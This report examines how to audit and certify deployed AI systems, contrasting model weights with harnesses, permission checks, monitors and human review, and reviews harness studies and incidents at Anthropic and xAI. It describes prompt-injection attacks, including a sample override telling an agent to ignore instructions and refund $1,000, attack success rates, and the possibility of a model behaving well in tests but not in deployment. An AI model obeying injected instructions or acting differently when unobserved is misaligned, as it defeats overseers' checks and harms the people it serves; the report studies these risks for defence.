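# Auditing the systems and people around an AI model

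## The parts of a deployed AI system and the meaning of an audit

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with the software, settings and staff that a company uses to put the model to work. The model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that its developer produced through training. Everything else is deployment infrastructure: the programs that run the weights, the instructions and tools that the company supplies, the automated checks, and the people who supervise the results. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. It treats a model as an essential component of an AI system, but not as a system until someone adds further parts such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the distinction matters in law because rules such as the Act give some duties to the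 provider of a model and others to the provider of a system.

In safety certification, an independent body checks something against written requirements and vouches for the result. Certification could cover only the model's weights or also the infrastructure around them. Following a single request through an invented system makes it easier to see how much of the system is weights and how much is infrastructure.

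### One refund request, part by part

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders and pay refunds. The shop is the deployer, the company that puts the system into use, and it rents the model from an AI developer. Under the shop's rules, the agent may refund up to $100 on its own, but an employee must approve anything larger. A customer writes that a $340 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

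The message reaches the model through serving software, which loads the weights onto computers, feeds text to them and sends back what they produce. This software also puts the text into the exact format that the model's training requires. *Agent harnesses*, documentation from the serving-software company Modular, lists some of the settings involved: the template for conversations, the parser that recognises tool requests, the tokens that end an answer, and the maximum length of text. A mistake in these settings can make a good model behave badly. If the parser misses a refund request, for example, the request remains ordinary text and no refund is made. Whoever hosts the model controls these settings. In this case that is the developer, but a shop running an openly published model on its own machines would control them itself.

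The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions and comes before the customer's words. It is built by filling in a template with facts about the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a single flexible template with slots for details such as the customer's name and length of membership. The shop's prompt includes the sentence "Refunds above $100 need approval." That sentence influences the model but does not force it to comply. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) class such standing guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". Anyone at the shop with permission to edit the prompt can change the sentence, and the new version may apply from the next conversation.

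The harness, which some engineers call scaffolding, is the program that turns the model into an agent. It sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. If the model requests a tool, the harness calls the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. It repeats this until the model produces a final answer, which goes to the customer. The shop's engineers can rewrite the harness without changing the model's weights, and so can the vendor if the shop bought it ready-made.

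Such changes can have large effects. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. They also cite a more controlled experiment on 169 tasks, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

Each time the harness sends its bundle of text, the model uses its weights to generate a reply piece by piece. This process is partly random, so the same input can produce different replies. The weights don't store anything about the customer between calls, so anything the model should take into account has to be in the text. Only the developer can change the weights, by further training, unless it has published them for others to modify.

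For the cracked lamp, the model's output is a tool call: the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount, $340. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a Claude model only emits a structured request. The shop's code then reads the details, performs the operation and returns a result. The model receives a description of the tool but not its code, so an engineer at the shop could make the same tool issue store credit instead of cash without changing the tool call.

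The permission check runs between the call and the payment. It is ordinary code that takes the tool's name and the amount, compares the request with the shop's rule, and returns an instruction to run, refuse or hold it. At $340, the check holds the request. *Guardrails and human review* describes how OpenAI's toolkit handles a hold. The run records an interruption where the tool would have executed, saves its state, and resumes from there after someone approves or rejects the request. The placement of a check also matters, because in that toolkit an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output check only for the agent that produces the final answer. Both could miss a refund that another agent pays in between, so OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect. The shop's engineers can change the check, and so can a manager in finance if the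 limit is a field on a settings page.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit which files, networks and machines an agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues point out that sandboxes and permissions fail independently. An agent can still do something destructive and unauthorised inside a sound sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

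A monitor checks messages, outputs, tool calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning, and flags or blocks signs of trouble. OpenAI's guide for builders describes classifiers for manipulative messages, filters for personal data and lists of forbidden terms. Its sample attack is a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Some monitors finish before the agent starts, while others run alongside it, which saves time but means the agent may have begun work before the flag appears. The shop, or a vendor it pays, decides what the monitor looks for and how sensitive it is. Here, the monitor flags the conversation because three damage claims have come from the same address in two months.

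Meanwhile the refund is waiting on an operator console, the screen from which an operator directs, assists or stops the system while it runs. The console shows the amount and as much of the conversation as its designers chose to include, and it records the operator's decision. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS warns its cloud customers that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing only for high-risk actions, giving people enough context and a defined time to decide, arranging cover for absences, and logging who made each decision and when. The console's developers can change the approval step by changing what the operator sees, and managers can change it just as much by doubling the number of requests per shift. In this case the operator approves the refund, the payment goes out, and the model writes the customer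 a reply.

The monitor's flag goes to a reviewer, a person who judges what monitors have flagged and decides how to respond. The next morning the reviewer reads the conversation and the earlier claims, and may close the case, ask for the lamp back or suspend the account. The managers who write the review guidelines and set the staffing control this step and can alter it without changing any software.

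The same system can be divided in other ways. Gertler and colleagues call the whole software layer around the model the "harness" and split it into eight components, including permissions, sandboxing, memory and verification. Their list covers software functions, but consoles and review teams need separate mention because the people who staff them can also fail.

### Evaluating, auditing, attesting and certifying

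The shop could commission four kinds of scrutiny, and it would be easy to mistake one for another in a sales brochure.

An evaluation is a test in which someone, usually the developer or the deployer and sometimes an outside laboratory, gives the AI an input and grades what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test for a support agent much like the shop's. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, call the refund tool for at most 100, and send a confirmation. The evidence includes the final state of the database as well as transcripts, because an agent can announce a refund that never took place. The result is a score for one combination of model, harness and tasks. Even a test of the "model" uses some harness, and Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together.

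Evaluators repeat each task because outputs vary. Even a high score can leave a large chance of failure over many conversations. If an agent respects the refund limit in 99% of independent conversations, it has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of respecting it in all of a hundred conversations. The score also doesn't show whether the permission check was switched on in the live shop.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far that thing meets requirements fixed in advance. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine, according to the ISO definition that the European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in *Audit*, but they may be the shop's own employees. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems*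 (2026) distinguishes internal audits from those by a business partner and those by an independent third party. An audit by a consultant working under the shop's control counts as internal.

Auditors collect evidence by asking staff, watching them work, reading records and repeating a safeguard themselves. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, ranks those methods in that order from weakest to strongest and says that asking alone is never enough. The standard concerns financial reporting, but a refund limit closely resembles the safeguards it covers. The audit report states which requirements the shop met and where it fell short.

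In an attestation, the company first makes a written claim. The shop's managers might state that throughout the year no refund above $100 went out without a person's approval. An independent accountant then gathers evidence and signs an opinion on that claim. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, the written claim should identify the date or period it covers. The accountant aims for "reasonable assurance", which *Definitions of Terms*, a glossary of American attestation standards, uses to mean high but not absolute confidence. The opinion addresses whether the claim is accurate when measured against agreed criteria, not whether $100 is a sensible limit. SOC 2 reports, which software companies commonly show to business customers, are attestations of this kind.

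Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly than accountants do. ISO/IEC applies it to any statement that something has met its requirements, including a company's own declaration, and uses "certification" for attestation by a third party. The accountants' narrower meaning applies below.

In certification, a certifier uses evidence from tests, inspections or audits to decide whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The certifier is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the product. The certificate is a statement that the standard is met, but ISO/IEC note that it gives no legal guarantee by itself. The certifier may repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw it when the holder no longer meets the requirements.

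### Scope, design and a year of operation

All of this applies only within the audit scope, the list of systems, sites, people and dates that an audit examines. The ISO definition in ERA's *Audit scope* describes it as the "extent and boundaries" of the audit, including physical locations, organisational units, activities and processes. Suppose the shop's auditor examines the agent's software and the operators at head office from January to December. If the reviewers work for a contractor in another city, they are outside the scope, and the audit report would still be accurate even if they ignored every flag for months.

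Auditors ask two things about each safeguard within the scope. The first is whether its design is sound, which under the PCAOB's test means that it would achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. An auditor can often settle this with a walkthrough, which follows one transaction through the company's real systems from start to finish. Here, that would be the $340 refund, from the customer's message to the bank payment. The walkthrough might reveal that the permission check applies to each tool call separately, so four refunds of $85 would add up to $340 with no approval. That is a design fault because it happens even when the check runs perfectly.

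The other is operating effectiveness, which is whether the safeguard worked throughout the period. Suppose the shop repairs the design so that the check adds up all refunds on an order. In March, during a rush of returns, an engineer raises the limit to $1,000 and doesn't remember to change it back until eleven days later. An auditor who visits in December finds the right code, the right limit and staff who describe the rule correctly.

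To find the gap, the auditor has to look at the rest of the year, for example by picking refunds from different dates and checking for a recorded approval behind each large one. If the auditor picks 25 dates at random, the chance of missing all eleven days is about 47%; with 60 dates, it is still about 16%. The log of changes to the limit would show the lapse immediately, provided the shop keeps one and engineers cannot edit it. The PCAOB says that testing over a longer period gives stronger evidence, but a safeguard can count as effective despite some deviations. The auditor would have to judge whether eleven days is a deviation or a failure, depending on how many large refunds went out in that time.

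Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must also find out whether the person performing a safeguard has the authority and competence to do it effectively. If an operator approves every request within two seconds, the approval records will be complete even though the safeguard has stopped working. The auditor would have to observe the operator or examine the timestamps closely to notice.

The rest of this report is about whether safety certification should cover deployment infrastructure as well as model weights. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while work on the most advanced AI has concentrated on the model. The next section discusses this contrast. We then examine five sets of documented incidents, asking for each which part failed, whether tests of the model alone would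 have shown the problem, and which check of the surroundings could have shown it.

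## Is safety a property of the model or of the whole system?

Safety engineers for cars, aircraft and medical devices begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate. They work back from the hazard to the faults that could cause it, human or technical, and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety, because it examines a product in the place where people use it. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can exert. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Such an analysis often produces a safety case, a structured argument with evidence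 that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment.

McDermid and colleagues use the term "upstream" safety for the work done by developers of the most advanced AI models. These companies test whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon or mount a cyber-attack, or could evade human control. They mostly test without a particular use in mind, since one model may have thousands. McDermid and colleagues find this unsurprising, but say the capabilities on the companies' lists are not hazards in the engineer's sense. A model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself might use them for something harmless, such as making pictures of cats or searching for signs of cancer.

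Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls this a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on such a case, a flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only. Whoever assesses the motor alone has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one actual car. Certifying an AI model on its own would pose the same problem, with far more arrangements to consider.

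### The argument from missing context

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University went further in an essay called *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument, which is mainly about misuse, is that whether an output does harm depends on how someone uses it. The model often lacks this information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it. A model that has to decide on its own will therefore help some people who intend harm and refuse some who don't, and further training won't supply the missing information. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

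Their best example is a phishing email. A message that asks someone to open an attachment before a project deadline is an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the attachment or the page behind the link, and the model that writes the text has access to neither. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can be used to check the attachment and the link, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

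Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse requests for them. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection (an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads). Much of what goes wrong with AI agents falls into these categories, so the essay supports audits of whole systems less than its title suggests.

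Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context. He wrote that each case needs careful judgment, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful.

A correction to the original essay supports O'Keefe here. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented, so the problem is missing context, as with phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, and one that many developers make, while refusing to write any emails would not be. Where a safeguard should go therefore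 depends both on whether the model lacks context and on how much everyone else loses if it refuses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is convincing as long as the model only writes text. If the same model works as an agent that also builds the fake login page and sends the message, it can see most of the context, and training it to refuse could work. The attacker could then split the job across several conversations, but a company that hosts the model can examine them together. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterward in this way is much easier than building the right refusals into the model, because an account may have hundreds of queries to examine.

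Published weights are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machine without a system prompt, monitor, permission check or account that a host could suspend. The developer can act only through how it trains the model and whether it releases the weights. O'Keefe's point is strongest here, although users can weaken the effects of the developer's training by training the model further. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defences elsewhere, such as mail scanners, still work, and that a release should be measured by how much risk it adds to what already exists. In 2024 they judged the added risk to be low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The first judgement depended on what models could do at the time.

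When a model's weights are published, a certifier has no single deployment to inspect. The certifier could assess the weights as if every surrounding safeguard were gone, or assess each deployer separately. A certificate based on the developer's own well-guarded service would provide very little evidence about the safety of copies run by others.

### When a safe and an unsafe agent pass the same tests

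Developers can reply that they test models thoroughly, and that good behaviour across thousands of tests should carry over to real use. Shuo Liu's 2026 paper *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* sets out when that inference fails.

An agent's history is everything it has seen and done up to some moment. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action given that history. The auditor wants to certify that the policy's risk in deployment, R_deploy(π), is no higher than some limit r. The evidence comes from a fixed evaluator Q, which runs the agent through tests and records transcripts. Q can produce only certain histories, which Liu calls its support. Suppose real use also produces a set of histories B outside that support, and failures there would make the safety claim false.

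For any policy that is safe everywhere, we can define a second policy that copies it on every history Q can produce but fails on every history in B. In testing, the two policies choose their actions in the same way at every step, so every transcript is equally likely under both. Any rule the auditor applies to the transcripts will therefore pass both policies equally often. If it passes the safe policy 95% of the time, it also passes the unsafe one 95% of the time, and running ten times as many tests doesn't help tell them apart.

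The refund agent from the previous section shows how B might arise. Suppose all the test conversations are short, but in the live shop the harness summarises long ones to save space, and the summary sometimes leaves out the rule about approvals. If this happens in 2% of live conversations, and the agent overpays every time, then R_deploy is 0.02. That is double a limit of r = 0.01, and none of the test scores would show it.

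In some cases the evaluator can reach B, but only rarely. If each test reaches B with probability ε, the number of tests the auditor needs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, which Liu writes as Ω(1/ε). If ε is one in 10,000, a thousand tests have only about a 9.5% chance of reaching B at least once, and the auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance.

The proof assumes that the auditor cannot rule out a policy that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. This is a worst case, and Liu doesn't estimate how often real models are like this. A model that could distinguish tests from real use would be an obvious candidate for this behavior. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay built on deliberately unrealistic hypotheticals, argues similarly that evaluations are useful but need assumptions to support predictions about inputs outside the test set.

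Liu calls the assumptions that restore the inference "bridge assumptions". One way to supply them is to expand the support, which for the shop would mean testing long conversations in the live harness until the tests cover B. Another is a structural restriction that rules out the unsafe policy, such as the shop's permission check, which lets the agent request a large refund but not pay it without approval. Auditors can also use trusted evidence other than behaviour, such as records showing that the live settings match the tested ones, or an examination of the model's internal workings. Most of these examples require the auditor to look at something other than the weights. Without a bridge assumption, Liu says, tests are still useful for finding bugs and estimating risk in situations like those tested.

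### The same weights in different harnesses

The harness determines much of what goes into a model's history, so changing it can put the model in situations no one has tested. Researchers have measured the effect by keeping the model fixed and swapping the harness.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 task attempts in total. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, a harness written for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of software repairs, a harness specialised for that work beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models did better in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) cautions that the leaderboard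 lacks data for many combinations of model, harness and benchmark, so the effects of the three can be only partly separated.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors and shortcuts in CORE-Bench Hard and ran newer models on the resulting 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks (94.9%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness, but only 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent with the same reasoning setting. The 95% confidence intervals, 83–99% and 36–66%, don't overlap. CORE-Agent was the worst harness for GPT-5.4 but the best for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in it and 32 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with reasoning switched off in both.

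A possible reason, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading the chart worked well after the original code had run cleanly. When models did so after abandoning the code or giving up, they were right only about half the time.

Other harness changes make no measurable difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial harnesses with METR's own, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples and Codex did in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus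 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

These findings are compatible because METR compared harnesses that all suited the models reasonably well, while CORE-Agent seems to have suited GPT-5.4 badly. Nobody could have told from the model's name alone whether a harness suited it.

Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks in four harnesses, and found that a single model's score varied by up to four tasks between harnesses. But when the experimenters reran one combination of model and harness unchanged, its score rose from 11 tasks to 13, so a difference half as large as the biggest one can appear by chance.

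Two harnesses can also have similar overall success rates while failing on different cases or in different ways. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model attempted the same 570 cases three times in each of two harnesses. The outcome differed on 134 cases, but the totals were close because 75 succeeded only in one harness and 59 only in the other. In one group of cases, changing a GLM model's harness cut the rate of acting too early from 66% to 29% and raised the rate of never acting from 1% to 37%. The overall failure rate hardly changed, but paying a refund too early and never paying it are very different problems for a shop.

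### Safety scores in different harnesses

The experiments above mostly measured success at tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety, using 60,112 scored answers from six models. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three simple harnesses: a loop with a few basic tools, a pair in which a critic reviews the first answer, and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and merges the results.

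Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in the loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that drop may come from how the tests measure safety. Splitting a multiple-choice question into parts usually removed the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for some questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and a fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. This is evidence against the idea that any change of harness disrupts a model's safety.

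Some individual models changed much more than the averages. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 32.2% of cases, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions, and the average across five models moved by 0.4 points. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The study used simple harnesses and mostly multiple-choice questions, so it offers limited evidence about agents that can spend money or delete files.

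Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, came closer to that situation. They gave agents 128 ordinary jobs, each with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a setup guide. The agents had simulated payment, messaging and deployment tools, and attempted each job three times. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the attack had succeeded. Four models ran in all three harnesses, with these attack success rates:

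| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 look equally vulnerable in OpenClaw, but in Hermes attacks succeed almost three times as often on DeepSeek-V4-Pro as on GLM-5.2. A buyer looking for the safest model would choose MiniMax M3 based on the OpenClaw results but GLM-5.2 based on the Nanobot results. The model still matters a great deal, since attack success rates within OpenClaw range from 31.2% to 80.9% across models.

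Recognising an attack was not enough to stop it. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded. All three harnesses did worst when the hidden instruction concerned the harness's own configuration, such as an instruction to weaken a security setting during an otherwise legitimate job.

*HarnessSafe* (2026) compared the effects of the model and the harness more directly, using 328 cases in which the attack depends on material that persists in the harness. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the model, the containment score was 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. With Claude Code as the harness, the score ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

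### What a certificate for a model could promise

A certificate that names only GLM-5.2 would cover one system in which 12.6% of these attacks succeed and another in which 54.7% do. It may not even identify the weights. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap weights behind the same online address without notice. *The name is not the model* reports a test in which two services advertising gemini-3.1-pro-preview differed greatly in safety behaviour. Other parts of the services could have caused the gap, so the test doesn't prove that the weights differed. Changes around a model can degrade a product, as Claude Code's regressions in 2026 showed.

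A certificate for the weights alone could still include some claims, such as how reliably the model refuses to produce material that is harmful in any context. It might also include a claim that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues list this argument, inability, among those available to developers. An inability claim is much harder to establish because it covers every harness. An auditor who tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it fails at nearly half of the reproduction tasks, but the same weights fail at only two of 39 in Codex CLI. The auditor would need to use the strongest harness available and allow for better ones that others write later, especially if the weights are public.

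Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to leave such tests to outsiders. A developer that builds the most powerful hacking system it can may learn that its model is good at hacking and have no way to prevent that use, so it has an incentive not to run the test.

For most other claims, the certificate would have to specify the configuration that the auditor tested, including the exact weights, the harness version, the system prompt, the tools and the permissions. It would also need evidence that the test environment matched its description, which it did not in the misconfigured security tests of 2026. A change to any part of the configuration could require a new test. Retesting need not be expensive. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, running one benchmark once cost on average between $13 and a little over $450, depending on the benchmark. Noticing the change is harder, because an engineer can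 edit a system prompt in a minute without telling the auditor.

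## Changes to prompts and settings: Claude Code and Grok

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an engineering postmortem dated April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights did not change, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted, and neither did the API, through which outside programs send requests to the model.

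| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Anthropic's tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault found |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No fault found |

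Claude Code sends a reasoning effort setting with each request, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic made medium effort the default because it was faster, although its own tests had shown it was slightly less capable, and told users in a dialog box. It later added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users kept the default. Nothing malfunctioned. Anthropic misjudged what users preferred, and an auditor would have found a documented decision backed by test results.

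Anthropic didn't know that the length limit was a fault. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablations) and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out.

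A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. If the tester runs the old and new versions on separate random samples of tasks, each version needs about 3,800 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 attempts each, the drop is about as large as the standard error of the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed, but a tester with a small test suite could still miss the drop.

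### How the caching fault worked

Like any harness, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again with each request. This includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has a record of why it made an edit or ran a command. Processing the same long text repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers cache text they have already processed and reuse it on the next request. After a period of inactivity, they delete it to make room.

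When a programmer returns to a Claude Code session after 90 minutes away, the cached text has gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce the processing needed for that first request. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code would have the API drop all the old reasoning except the most recent block, and would then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

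The bug was that once a session had crossed the one-hour mark, Claude Code instructed the API on every later request to keep only the latest block of reasoning. As the session continued, the model could still see its edits and commands but few of its reasons for them. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and the reasoning for the current task was removed too. The model kept working, but users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

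The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product) and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the customer version. Finding the cause took over a week.

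The overlap between the changes added to the confusion. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, a programmer who worked without long breaks would have seen Claude Code recover, but one who left sessions open over lunch would have had the caching fault for another three days. Both might then have been affected by the length limit on April 16. Anthropic had been investigating reports since early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

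Tests of the model through the API would have missed the caching fault, because the API was following the instructions in Claude Code's requests. A test of the public version of Claude Code could have caught it by leaving a session idle for an hour, resuming it, and inspecting the second and third requests.

### Faults in the serving software in 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the summer before, one layer closer to the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which the company published that September, describes three overlapping faults in the software and settings that run the model's weights.

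From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much larger text limit. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour of August 31 the share reached 16%. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later messages would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

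Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the same model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where a tester would have had to send more than 250,000 requests to expect a single misrouted one.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions that method missed the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in late August 2025, thinking they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work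 in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules that limit engineers' access to conversations also slowed the search. The company promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a software engineer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and thought Anthropic was simply going to "lean more aggressively into evals". In 2026 evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, which gives Hearn some support, although unit tests also missed the caching fault.

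### Grok in May and July 2025

Customers lost time and usage because of the faults at Anthropic. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changes to a system prompt led to harmful output in public. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on Musk's social network X.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) calls the genocide claims false. xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue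 Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). xAI did not name the employee, CNN reported.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss. The company had had a warning three months earlier. In February, an employee had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that this person had not asked anyone for confirmation.

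No test of Grok's weights could have predicted either edit. The model was following its instructions, and the controls on who could write those instructions failed.

In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the July incident to an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update changed code upstream of the chatbot and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok matched it. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

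xAI found the responsible lines through ablations, the same method that Anthropic used in 2026. It could have run that experiment before release, using hostile threads as the test material. A test with polite questions would probably have shown nothing, since these instructions did their damage by making Grok copy what was already in the thread.

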